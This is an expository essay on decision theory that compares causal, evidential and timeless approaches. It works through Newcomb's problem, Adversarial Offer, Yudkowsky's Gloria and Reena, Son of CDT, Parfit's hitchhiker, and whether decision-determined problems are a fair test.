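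Yudkowsky argues that CDT is the wrong way to calculate expected utility if the way others treat an agent depends at all on its dispositions, even to a degree of 0.0001. In Newcomb's problem, a dependence of that size is worth $100. CDT ignores it and rates taking both boxes $1,000 better than taking one, when on average it is only $900 better. Taking both boxes is still the right choice, and Yudkowsky allows that CDT may choose correctly in such a case. But he adds that in continuous decisions, such as how much money to put into each of several projects, a small error in valuation produces a small error in the choice.

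In smooth problems like the one below, Yudkowsky is right that CDT goes wrong as soon as there is any dispositional influence, but the loss shrinks much faster than the influence does. In this example, which is not Yudkowsky's, an agent picks a number x and directly earns 100x − x² dollars. A perfect predictor has also set aside k dollars for the agent for each unit of x it expected the agent to pick. CDT treats the predictor's money as fixed and recommends x = 50. The best disposition is to pick 50 + k/2, so CDT's choice is wrong for any k other than zero, but the loss is only k²/4 dollars. That is 25 cents when k = 1 and a quarter of a cent when k = 0.1, so making the influence ten times weaker makes the loss a hundred times smaller.

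Another of his reasons for denying that there is a threshold is that one would make sense only if paying attention to dispositions had some drawback, such as worse results on other problems. He sees none, because an agent who counts dispositional influences will handle action-determined problems exactly as before. That is true of an agent who knows the mechanism, but one who has to infer it from statistics could mistake a gene's effect for a disposition's, and would then give up the gum and lose its protection. When the suspected influence is tiny, the chance of such a mistake could easily outweigh the gain.

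### Paying not to know

Since CDT responds only to causal influence, a small amount of it can reverse the theory's advice. Yudkowsky describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor usually fills box B on the basis of a forecast, but in 10% of cases waits until the agent has acted and fills the box only if the agent took box B alone. Assume that the forecasts are perfect and that the agent doesn't know which case it is in. Let p be the agent's probability that the box is full if the predictor moves first. Then CDT gives:

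One box: 0.9 × p × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000

Two boxes: 0.9 × p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The first term is the same in both lines, so one box is ahead by $99,000. A CDT agent therefore takes only box B, for the sake of the 10% chance that doing so will bring in the million. A predictor that moves first can foresee this and fills the box too. The agent gets $1,000,000 in every case. (A chance of moving second of anything more than 0.1% would have been enough.)

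Before the predictor makes any move, a friend offers to find out which case it will be. If the agent accepts, it has a 90% chance of hearing that the predictor will move first. It will then take both boxes, the predictor will foresee this too, and the agent will get $1,000. It has a 10% chance of hearing that the predictor will move second, in which case it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Its expected payoff is

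0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900

The agent gets $1,000,000 for certain if it remains ignorant. Knowing the truth would therefore cost it $899,100 on average, so a CDT agent that values only money should pay any smaller sum to keep the friend quiet. Yudkowsky regards this as a terrible sign in a decision theory. It is also awkward for anyone whose reason for preferring CDT to EDT is that EDT agents sometimes pay to avoid information.

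The timing of the offer matters. If the friend turned up unexpectedly after a predictor that moves first had filled the box, a CDT agent would be glad to listen, because the contents would no longer depend on whether it listened. In 90% of cases, it would learn that it could safely take the $1,000 from box A as well.

A causal theorist can defend paying for the friend's silence on the grounds that being informed would change what the predictor does, just as a negotiator may prefer not to learn how far her employer would let her go. Yudkowsky considers a similar defense of CDT agents who pay to commit themselves before a prediction, which is that they are trying to influence someone else's move and their own preferences never reverse. This explains why the payment makes sense to a CDT agent, but only an agent that will follow CDT after learning that the predictor moved first has a reason to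 avoid learning it. An agent that would still take one box would get the million whether or not it was informed, so it would have no reason to pay.

### Selling boxes to a CDT agent

In Newcomb's problem a CDT agent leaves with a thousand dollars, and its defenders can argue that it made the best of a bad situation. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which a CDT agent hands over money it could have kept. In their case, Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe that her prediction is accurate with probability 0.75. The buyer has no way of randomizing that she cannot predict.

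Whichever box the buyer chooses, there is a 25% chance that it contains the $3. A purchase is therefore worth

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

and he would do better to buy nothing. But a CDT buyer values each box by how likely it is to contain money before he takes his own choice into account. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, a purchase of the first box, and a purchase of the second. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is a half or more. CDT values that box at no less than

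0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

and recommends buying it. As soon as the buyer has paid and treats the purchase as evidence, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty. Nor does it help to foresee this. If he is 75% sure that the seller expected him to buy the first box, CDT values the second at $1.25 or more, but once he settles on the second, the same reasoning favors the first.

If the seller's accuracy is the same for every buyer who makes the same choice, the problem is decision-determined. Buying either box gives a 25% chance of gaining $2 and a 75% chance of losing $1, while buying nothing gives $0. TDT should therefore decline. EDT also declines, as do other theories that take one box in Newcomb's problem, according to Oesterheld and Conitzer. The example is thus evidence against CDT outside its class, but not for TDT in particular.

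An extension of the case turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she proposes to cancel Tuesday's offer for $0.20. The buyer cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. A CDT buyer knows that he will buy a box if the offer goes ahead, and on Monday he expects that purchase to lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing. This is a Dutch book, a set of deals that guarantees a loss, and it works even though the seller's predictions are often wrong. The buyer pays because of what he expects to do on Tuesday, so an agent who followed EDT on Monday but knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would pay as well.

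Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the replies open to a causal theorist. One is that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough, but the seller does not need to be very accurate. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT buyer then values at least one box's contents at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys contains $0.945 on average, so the seller still profits. People are at least this predictable in similar games. An online rock-paper-scissors program mentioned in the paper had won 61% more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

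Tossing a coin would protect the buyer if the seller could not predict how it would land, but CDT never gives him a positive reason to toss one. At best he is indifferent between the boxes, and he may break the tie predictably. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a seller who watches the buyer and empties both boxes if she sees him randomize. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so a CDT buyer avoids it and goes back to choosing a box in a way the seller can predict.

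A defender might instead say that such cases are irrelevant, much as testing a car underwater would be. This reply fits Yudkowsky's classification best, but it in effect withdraws CDT's advice from problems on which the advice does badly. The drawback is that the defender would presumably also have to withdraw the advice from Newcomb's problem, where causal theorists have most wanted to defend it.

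One can also accept the loss and say that agents reasonably see things differently at different times. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay to commit itself to one box before the prediction but not afterwards, because it can influence the contents only until then. In the version with the Monday offer, the prediction was already complete on Sunday. The buyer still expects a loss on one day and a profit on the next, and the only change that could explain this is that Tuesday's choice has become his present choice. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, discusses this version and a paper by Gallow, also from 2021, as cases that suggest CDT gives problematic advice when decisions come in sequence.

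The remaining replies revise CDT. Some causal theorists require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning it must still look best once the agent is confident of making it. None of the three options is ratifiable, since a buyer confident of taking one box would prefer the other, and a buyer confident of declining would expect money in both. Another revision has the agent follow the plan it would have liked to commit to in advance. Such an agent refuses the Monday offer and buys nothing on Tuesday, but it still buys a box if there is only a single offer, because it then has no earlier decision from which to plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the advice would then depend on trivial details. On one version of this revision, an agent facing Newcomb's problem would take one box if it had decided whether to eat a peppermint before Omega made its prediction, but would take both if it had faced no earlier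 decision.

A more promising revision lets the buyer use several probability distributions and judge each option by the one that is worst for it. He then rejects each box because it may well be empty, and keeps his dollar. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because that brings $1,000 more under every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer call Adversarial Offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, and the arithmetic supports them if the buyer is predictable and uses a single distribution. But a theory can avoid the loss without giving up the dominance argument, so the example does not settle how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem.

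### Repeated play and reputation

A CDT agent will take one box when doing so causes a large enough benefit later. Suppose it expects to face Newcomb's problem again tomorrow, with a predictor that bases its forecasts on the agent's past behavior. Taking only box B today costs $1,000, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a full box tomorrow by more than 0.1 percentage points. The agent takes one box because of this effect on tomorrow's box, not because of the million that may already be in today's.

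Reputation works in the same way. Yudkowsky considers a traveler stranded in a desert who promises to pay a passing driver for a rescue. If the driver decides by checking whether the traveler has kept past promises, the rescue depends only on past acts, and a CDT agent will keep its promises so that it can be rescued again. But if the driver also notices a blush or a stutter as the traveler makes the promise, the driver is responding to a future choice, and CDT no longer accounts for everything relevant to that choice.

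A predictor need not rely on an agent's reputation, even when the problem is repeated. Yudkowsky imagines one that is right 90% of the time about each choice, whatever the agent did in earlier rounds. If an agent takes one box five times and then takes both, there is a 90% chance that the opaque box is empty in the sixth round, whereas a predictor relying on the agent's history would probably have filled it. Taking one box in one round has no effect on the next, so a CDT agent takes both boxes every time.

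A known last round can prevent a CDT agent from building a reputation for taking one box. Suppose there are five rounds. In the fifth, the agent has no later rounds to consider, so it will take both boxes. The predictor can work this out and leaves the opaque box empty in that round, whatever happens earlier. Taking one box in round four therefore gains the agent nothing in round five, so it takes both in round four as well, which the predictor can also work out. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round. Yudkowsky argues that it applies even if nobody knows how many rounds there will be, as long as everyone knows that the number is below some limit, however large.

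The argument depends on a predictor that anticipates the agent's reasoning. Compare it with a predictor that fills the box in the first round and afterwards simply copies, filling the box if the agent took one box in the previous round and leaving it empty otherwise. This second game is action-determined. Over five rounds, the totals are:

| Agent | Predictor that copies the previous round | Predictor that foresees every choice |
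|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | $5,001,000 | $5,000 |
| Agent who always takes one box | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 |

The CDT agent plays optimally against the copying predictor, taking one box in the first four rounds and both boxes in the last. When the predictor foresees every choice, the CDT agent earns a thousandth of what the other agent earns.

A small doubt about the predictor also stops the unraveling. Suppose the agent assigns probability s to facing the copying predictor rather than the one that foresees every choice. Taking one box in the fourth round costs $1,000 and raises the chance of a full box in the fifth by s, so it is worthwhile if s is greater than 0.001. The same calculation applies to each earlier round, so an agent with that much doubt takes one box in the first four rounds and both in the fifth. If the predictor does foresee every choice, it fills the first four boxes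 and leaves the fifth empty. The agent then gets $4,001,000, which is $999,000 less than it would have earned by taking one box throughout.

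## The agent that does best on every decision-determined problem

A CDT agent leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000. Yudkowsky asks what an agent would have to be like to get the most out of every decision-determined problem, and he calls her Gloria. She knows the mechanism of the problem she faces, so she knows how likely each outcome is for agents of each decision-type. Let P_d(o) be the chance of outcome o for an agent with decision-type d. For every choice open to her, Gloria calculates

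V(d) = Σ u(o) · P_d(o)

where the sum is over all possible outcomes. She then makes the choice with the highest value, settling ties by alphabetical order. Against a predictor that is right 90% of the time, V is $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two, so she takes one box.

EDT gives the same two figures, but Gloria derives hers from the mechanism rather than from records of how other people fared. This difference matters in the chewing gum problem, where, if the map may include background facts such as the gene, it shows that gum lowers the risk of death, so she chews.

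Randy, the CDT agent who had to choose between two buttons, watches Gloria take one box and tells her she would be $1,000 richer if she took both. He may suppose she believes her choice causes the box to be filled. Yudkowsky replies that only a CDT agent would need that belief to take one box. Gloria could be a short computer program that reads a description of the problem and compares the values of V.

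### Why no agent outperforms her

Any other agent with Gloria's utilities makes some choice, however it reasons, so it has some decision-type d. The mechanism gives every agent of that type the same chance of each payoff, so this agent's expected payoff is V(d). Gloria's expected payoff is the highest value of V, so the other agent's cannot exceed it. Another agent may still get more than Gloria by luck, as when a 90% accurate predictor wrongly predicts that someone who takes both boxes will take only one, but it cannot do better on average.

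The proof needs four assumptions:

- Gloria knows the mechanism. If she is wrong about the predictor's accuracy, she may choose badly while a less careful agent happens to choose well.
- One map covers all agents. A predictor that hated Gloria's way of calculating could leave her poorer than anyone else.
- V has a maximum. If an agent may name any whole number n and receives 1,000 − 1,000/n dollars, every choice has a better one above it, and Gloria has nothing to pick.
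- Her list of choices includes every way of choosing that her rivals have, including the use of a coin.

Suppose a predictor knows an agent's odds of taking each of two boxes, but not how a coin will land, and puts $100 in the box the agent is less likely to take. An agent certain to take one box gets nothing, while one that tosses a fair coin gets $50 on average. The coin-tosser would beat Gloria if her list contained only the two boxes. But if her list contains every probability q of taking the left-hand box, her expected payoff in dollars is 100 × min(q, 1 − q), which she maximizes by tossing the coin herself.

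The proof is short because the payoff in a decision-determined problem depends only on the agent's choice, so an agent that knows the payoffs can pick the best one. Yudkowsky presents Gloria as a construction and does not yet claim that she is rational. She can only reply "not applicable" to problems outside this class, such as one where a driver in the desert responds to a stranded traveler's blushes and some people blush more readily than others. Yudkowsky claims that TDT is a more general procedure, which matches Gloria on decision-determined problems and also works on others.

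### Consistency over time

An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes to choose, it still prefers the choice it would have planned. A puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais shows how people can fail this test. Many prefer a sure $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, yet prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Yudkowsky turns these preferences into a game. At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, at 12:05, a switch determines whether the player gets the sure $2,400 or the gamble. Before noon, the player pays a penny to set the switch to the gamble. If the game continues after the roll, the player pays another penny to set it back.

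A CDT agent that pays to commit itself to one box seems to have the same fault, although its defenders say that it only wants to influence Omega's forecast. Yudkowsky answers that Omega predicts people who decide on the spot as accurately as people who committed a week ago. An agent that takes one box at the last minute gets the same million without paying to commit. He calls a problem time-invariant if the payoff from a choice does not depend on when the agent settles on it. Every decision-determined problem has this property, because the time of the decision plays no part in its mechanism.

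The causal theorist can object that someone who commits early causes the million to be in the box, while someone who decides late merely receives it. To challenge this objection, Yudkowsky describes Newcomb's Soda, a case where an evidential theorist would need a similar objection. Subjects in a trial drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it will receive $1,000,000. The other creates a desire for vanilla. Each subject then chooses an ice cream, and those who eat vanilla get an extra $1,000. In past trials, 90% of the people who chose each flavor had drunk the matching soda.

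Before drinking, an EDT agent values a commitment to vanilla at $501,000 and one to chocolate at $500,000, because committing early gives no evidence about which soda it will receive. After drinking, it values choosing chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000. It would therefore commit to vanilla beforehand, but choose chocolate afterward if it had not committed. It can defend this reversal by saying that only the later choice is evidence about which soda it received. Yudkowsky thinks causal theorists cannot reject this defense and keep their own, because in both cases a given choice has the same outcome whenever the agent makes it.

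That argument is persuasive if outcomes determine whether two choices are relevantly alike. But a theorist who thinks that choosing means causing things has a reason to accept one protest and reject the other. Yudkowsky openly takes the first view, describing himself as prejudiced toward outcomes as the final criterion.

### Wishing for a different procedure

Reflective consistency extends the test from single choices to decision procedures. An agent is reflectively consistent if, judging by outcomes alone, it would not prefer to run a different decision procedure. A dynamically inconsistent agent always fails, because it would prefer a procedure that made its later choices fit its earlier plans. The agent must judge by outcomes alone because otherwise it could pass, however badly it did, by valuing its own style of reasoning above any sum of money.

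An agent can fail this test without reasoning badly. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that will kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, and that monitors the agent's thoughts to check. A loving parent would rewrite her decision procedure to comply if she could. The problem is not decision-determined, because the outcome depends on the procedure she uses and not only on her decision. On decision-determined problems, Gloria has no reason to want a different procedure, because none has a higher expected payoff.

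A CDT agent does have a reason. Suppose it can edit its own program and expects to face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, with a perfect predictor that has not yet examined it. It can leave its procedure alone or add an exception requiring it to take only box B in Newcomb's problem. Both options have ordinary causal effects on what Omega will find:

Keep the old procedure: box B is empty, and the agent gets $1,000

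Add the exception: box B is full, and the agent gets $1,000,000

CDT therefore recommends the edit at any price below $999,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct theory should endorse its own use. They report that some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, regard the inconsistency over time as rational.

### Reena's resolution

Adding an exception for each foreseen problem would be tedious, and some problems arrive without warning. Yudkowsky therefore considers Reena, a CDT agent who can make resolutions she is certain to keep. If she knows only that some decision-determined problem is coming, she cannot choose a particular act in advance, but she can resolve to do whatever Gloria would do. To prepare for surprises, she can extend the resolution to every problem that is decision-determined but not action-determined. Since she and Gloria already agree on action-determined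 problems, Yudkowsky concludes that Reena "transforms herself wholly into Gloria".

He explains that a resolution made in advance changes both what Reena will do and what she is disposed to do, so she counts its effects on everyone who responds to her disposition. This covers surprises too, because a resolution she makes today comes before Omega's examination even if Omega examines her next month and tells her about the boxes only after filling them.

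The argument fails if Omega examines Reena before she considers her resolution. Suppose Omega examines her on Monday and fills the box or leaves it empty, she considers her resolution on Tuesday, and she chooses on Wednesday. The problem is decision-determined, because Monday's forecast and Wednesday's winnings depend only on her choice on Wednesday. But the box's contents are already set by Tuesday, and CDT treats them as fixed, so by the usual dominance argument it rates resolving to take both boxes as worth $1,000 more than resolving to take one.

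CDT therefore tells her to make an exception for forecasts Omega has already made. By her own standards, her best resolution is to act like Gloria when the examination comes after the resolution, and like a CDT agent when it came before.

Other parts of Yudkowsky's manuscript support this limit. He imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which box B may hold a device that could save the Earth from a black hole. A CDT agent standing before the box agrees that it should have changed its procedure earlier, but believes it is now too late. It also agrees that it should have adopted a procedure that would not think it too late, but believes it is too late for that as well. Yudkowsky calls this a blind spot that reproduces itself under reflection. Tuesday's Reena has the same blind spot, although she has not yet had to choose. In his abstract, Yudkowsky claims more cautiously that a CDT agent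 will choose to imitate a timeless one "on a large class of problems".

### The successor that CDT would choose

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) states the general result that CDT, applied at time t, recommends becoming an agent that will always do what would have been best given the causal relations at t. The new agent does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after t but badly in those that began before.

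A Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy shows how CDT's recommendation can change over time. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Under CDT, the agent should rewrite itself to cooperate if it can do so before being copied, because the copy will inherit the change and the agent will get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, CDT recommends against the rewrite because it treats the other player's choice to rewrite itself as independent. Both then defect and get 1. The agent's aims are the same throughout, but it can causally influence the copy's design only before the copying.

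Discussions of decision theory online call the new agent "Son of CDT". Arbital's *Son of CDT* remarks that such an agent treats the moment when its parent wrote its code as having a "magical significance". With a perfect predictor, the winnings are:

| When Omega examined the agent | Unmodified CDT agent | Son of CDT | Gloria |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the rewrite | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
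| Before the rewrite | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The gap between Son of CDT and Gloria depends on the agent knowing the date of the examination. If it expects never to learn the date, it must use the same rule for both rows. Let r be the probability it assigns to the examination having come before the rewrite. Adopting a one-box rule causes an expected gain of (1 − r) × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so CDT recommends that rule, and Reena chooses as Gloria does, unless r is above 0.999.

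Soares and Fallenstein argue that anyone with a copy of an artificial agent's original code could create such a case at will. In their Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher who has the code can release a virus that will cost the agent and the researcher $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. After he obtains the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the agent can install a patch that makes it refuse all such demands. The researcher knows this and works out from the original code whether the agent will install the patch.

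An agent that installs the patch faces no virus and loses nothing. But CDT treats the agent's choice as having no influence on what the researcher concludes from the old code. Let s be the agent's probability that he concludes it will install the patch. If he does, he leaves it alone whatever it actually does. If he does not, he releases the virus, and the patch turns a loss of $100 million into one of $150 million. By CDT's calculation, the patch therefore has an expected cost of

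(1 − s) × $50 million

An agent that is sure s is zero would pay $49 million to avoid the patch. On a strict reading, this problem is not decision-determined, because the agent faces the demand only if the researcher releases the virus. Reena's week with Omega is a decision-determined problem that illustrates the same point with smaller sums.

One way to rescue Yudkowsky's claim is to have Reena believe that she may be in a simulation. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider that an agent in Newcomb's problem may be a simulation that the predictor is running to make its forecast. If so, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box. Suppose the agent assigns this possibility probability s and cares about the money that the real agent will receive. Taking one box then gains s × $1,000,000 and costs (1 −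 s) × $1,000, so CDT recommends it whenever s is greater than 1/1,001. If Omega simulated Reena's whole week on Monday, then what feels to her like Tuesday may be part of the simulation, and she has a causal reason to copy Gloria without any exception for earlier forecasts.

But Omega may have studied Reena's character instead of simulating her. Cooper and colleagues also develop an approach that doesn't model the world as running simulations. For each approach, they prove that under certain conditions the policies CDT recommends include the one that would have been best to adopt beforehand. The reply thus depends on unusual beliefs about one's own location, which Yudkowsky never mentions in his argument about Reena.

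### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Another response is to build the earlier standpoint into the theory, so that the agent needs no resolution. The philosopher Christopher Meacham made a proposal of this kind in 2010. He considers it regrettable if a theory's followers act differently from how they would have bound themselves to act, given the chance. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, a thesis on policy-based theories, describes his alternative. The agent considers complete strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem, and evaluates them using its initial probabilities, the ones it ought to have had before receiving any evidence. If c is the initial probability function and π a strategy, the value of π is

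Σ u(o) · c(o : π)

with a further average over the candidates for c if the agent is unsure of it. The colon leaves open whether the strategy should count as evidence for the outcome or as a cause of it. Barnett argues for the causal reading, because being the sort of person who smokes or chews gum is still evidence of a bad lesion or gene. An evidential version would therefore advise against smoking even at the level of strategies.

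Barnett also doubts that the agent should go back to its initial probabilities. Following the philosopher Preston Greene, the thesis argues that someone who takes one box is reasoning causally from an earlier time, which does not require forgetting what they have since learned. Barnett's policy-based causal decision theory (PCDT) keeps the agent's current probabilities and changes the place where it intervenes on the causal diagram. A new node represents the agent's policy, with arrows to both the act and Omega's prediction. Let πₐ be the policy of doing a in the present problem, with a hat again marking an intervention:

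PCDT: expected utility of act a = Σ u(o) · p(o | π̂ₐ)

CDT sets the act without changing the prediction, whereas PCDT sets the policy, which changes both the act and the prediction. Against the 90% predictor, PCDT therefore recommends taking one box. If the diagram shows every mechanism's use of the agent's decision-type as an arrow from the policy node, then p(o | π̂_d) equals P_d(o), and PCDT recommends the choice Gloria makes.

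A rule of acting as one would have committed oneself to act needs some care. Barnett gives the example of a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, with a $100 discount for anyone who preregistered last year. The best plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. But the agent cannot remember whether it preregistered, and gives this a probability of p. Joining now is worth

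p × $50 + (1 − p) × (−$50) = $100p − $50

so it should join only if p is at least one half. A theory that told it to carry out its part of the best plan regardless would sometimes lose it money. Barnett avoids this by letting policies differ only in the act now under consideration, which leaves p the same for both and gives CDT's answer.

PCDT must still specify when the policy came into existence. Omega examined Reena on Monday. If the policy node stands for a disposition that she already had then, setting it on Wednesday changes the forecast in the diagram, and she takes one box. If it stands for whatever her Tuesday resolution produced, it comes too late to change the forecast, and she takes both. Barnett favors the earlier date, arguing that choosing to take one box also means choosing to have been the kind of agent that does so. The thesis allows that a supporter of CDT could accept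 this connection between act and policy and still deny that the policy's effects matter to the decision.

The essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* suggests treating such verdicts as a form of cooperation with one's past self, separate from the theory of choice. The question of dates arises here too. Before Omega's examination, Reena would have wanted her later self to take one box, but by Tuesday she wants it to take both, so she would still have to decide which past self to cooperate with.

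## Whether decision-determined problems are a fair test

On average, Gloria earns at least as much as any other agent on every decision-determined problem. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still deny that she chooses well, because high earnings are poor evidence of good choices when a problem rewards bad ones. Decision theorists have argued since the 1970s about whether Newcomb's problem rewards bad choices.

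### The argument from riches

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem can expect to end up far richer than people who take both. Since everyone involved wants to be rich, one-boxing seems to be the rational choice. Lewis's 1981 paper "Why Ain'cha Rich?" gave this argument its usual name, though Lewis did not accept it. He argued that causal theorists had never turned down a million dollars, because there was no million in the box for them to take.

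Gibbard and Harper had already made a similar reply in 1978, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. They concede that one-boxers tend to leave as millionaires, but conclude only that if a good predictor pays well for the irrational behavior it expects, "irrationality will be richly rewarded".

James Joyce gave the reply its best-known form in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). In his version of the problem, which has no boxes, a psychologist stops you on the way to the bank on Monday and offers you $1,000. He explains that on Friday he predicted your answer, and that he put $1,000,000 in your account if he expected you to refuse. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, praises this version for showing plainly that refusing the money does nothing to bring about the deposit.

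Joyce's Rachel accepts the $1,000. Irene refuses it, finds a million in her account, and asks Rachel why she isn't rich. Rachel answers that she is not the type the psychologist expects to refuse, so the million was never in her account and $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Rachel says she does, but Joyce thinks this concedes nothing, because Rachel is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

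In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells defends Rachel with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer fills the closed one for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and green-eyed Green takes both. Because of the observer's policy, Blue makes about $1,000,000 a month and Green about $1,000, even though Blue gives up $1,000 every time and Green makes no mistake.

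Wells also criticizes a common version of the argument from riches, that a rational agent should take one box because one-boxing has the higher expected return. The expected return here is the value that EDT gives each option, so the argument assumes that EDT is correct. Wells thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation, where the best explanation of why one-boxers are richer is that they choose more rationally. He then offers a rival explanation, in which the predictor scans people's brains for a neural property E that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. One-boxers would then be richer because the predictor favors people with E, just as the observer favors people with blue eyes.

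### An indifferent predictor

Yudkowsky calls a problem fair if doing worse than other agents on it reflects badly on an agent's rationality. He requires that the agent lose systematically, since anyone can have bad luck, and that it foresee the loss. A carrier of the gene in the chewing-gum problem meets both conditions without choosing badly, so Yudkowsky also considers what the problem's mechanism responds to.

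A causal theorist might say that Omega punishes rational agents, just as the predictor who hates Q punishes Q's followers. Yudkowsky replies that the two problems are quite different. If the predictor empties the box for every follower of Q and fills it for everyone else, whatever they choose, then everybody takes both boxes. Omega instead fills the box for anyone it expects to take only that box, even someone who picks options alphabetically.

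Because decision-determined problems are algorithm-invariant, nobody can earn more in them just by holding a certain theory. Yudkowsky thinks decision theorists already accept this standard, because the rows of their payoff tables list choices. They would be outraged if a colleague defended Q with a table that gave Q's followers $1,000,000 and CDT's followers $1,000 for the same act. He argues that Rachel wishes only to be someone who would refuse the $1,000, not to have Irene's genes or way of reasoning. Anyone who would refuse it, for whatever reason, gets the million.

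Yudkowsky and Soares add that "this problem rewards irrationality" is a good explanation only when there is independent evidence that the winning theory is bad. Choosing alphabetically gives poor results in almost every other problem, so its success with a predictor who rewards it doesn't count in its favor. EDT gives poor advice in the medical cases. But a theory that takes one box and also chews the gum has no such record of poor advice, and taking one box can't be used as evidence against it, because whether that choice is irrational is the point in dispute.

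These answers show that Newcomb's problem rewards a choice, not a theory. They also expose an ambiguity in Wells's brain scan. If E merely tends to accompany a taste for one box, it is like eye color, and Gloria would take both boxes. If E is the physical basis of the disposition to take one box, then someone who became a one-boxer before the scan would come to have E, whereas nobody can get blue eyes by resolving to take one box. Still, by the time the agent chooses, the scan's result is as fixed as eye color. Omega's indifference to theories does not give the agent a reason to ignore the extra $1,000 at that point.

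MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) questions whether there is a sharp line between genes and predictors. Suppose a physical process inclines people to take one box and also puts money in that box. Functional decision theory treats this process like a gene and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the process works through a go-between, who sees that it will make someone a one-boxer and fills the box for that reason. MacAskill expects the theory to recommend taking one box in this case, and he finds it arbitrary that adding a go-between would change the recommendation.

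By Yudkowsky's definitions, the go-between need not make any difference. If the process would have been the same whatever the agent was disposed to choose, the boxes' contents do not depend on the agent's decision-type, and Gloria takes both boxes in both versions. She takes one box only if the go-between responds strongly enough to her disposition. The value of taking one box rises smoothly with the strength of that response. Her choice changes abruptly where the two options are equal in value, as any choice between two options does.

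### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky also considers a broader objection, that the purpose of making decisions is to get good results through action. Predictors give decisions other effects, so on this view testing agents against them is like paying people to believe that the sky is green. He answers with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

A traveler's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and the only other driver around stops. The traveler promises a reward if the driver takes him home. But the traveler never does what will be worse for him, and once he is home, paying will be worse for him. He therefore knows he will break his promise. He is also bad at lying, so the driver knows it too and leaves him there.

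In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and gas, and the reward is $100. The driver is as selfish as the traveler. He gains $80 from a traveler who pays and loses $20 on one who doesn't, so he should attempt a rescue whenever the chance of being paid is above one in five. He does not care how travelers reason and has no wish to reward irrationality. Yudkowsky compares the travelers to two kinds of sealed box, one that produces $100 when carried out of the desert and one that produces nothing, and the driver only wants to avoid carrying the second kind.

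Yudkowsky and Soares use larger sums. Payment is $1,000, death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. If she is equally accurate about honest and dishonest travelers, their expected losses are:

Traveler who will pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

Traveler who will not pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Yet a CDT agent that reaches the city won't pay, because the rescue is over and paying would only cause a loss. An EDT agent won't pay either, because it already knows that it has arrived.

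The hitchhiker's case shows that a predictor need not be perverse to react to what people are going to choose, since selfish people do it all the time for ordinary reasons. But the causal theorist's main reply still stands, because Gibbard and Harper's moral does not depend on the predictor's motive. A causal theorist such as Rachel could envy the honest traveler his ride, and agree that it is useful to be trustworthy and that the traveler should make himself trustworthy if he can. She could still deny that a traveler who is safely home has a self-interested reason to hand over $100.

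Strictly speaking, this case also breaks Yudkowsky's rule that a decision-determined problem may refer only to choices the agent definitely faces, because a traveler whom the driver abandons never has to decide whether to pay.

### Blushes and honest faces

Yudkowsky gives other reasons why a real rescue would not be a purely decision-determined problem. Some people blush more easily than others, and some sincerely believe they will pay and then do not. He calls a problem decision-contaminated when the agent's decision-type has some influence before the act but other traits matter too, and he thinks ordinary life is full of such problems. His example of a realistic driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent decades learning to read tiny facial movements. Anyone who meets such a driver does not face an action-determined problem, and Yudkowsky sees little point in complaining that real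 life is unfair.

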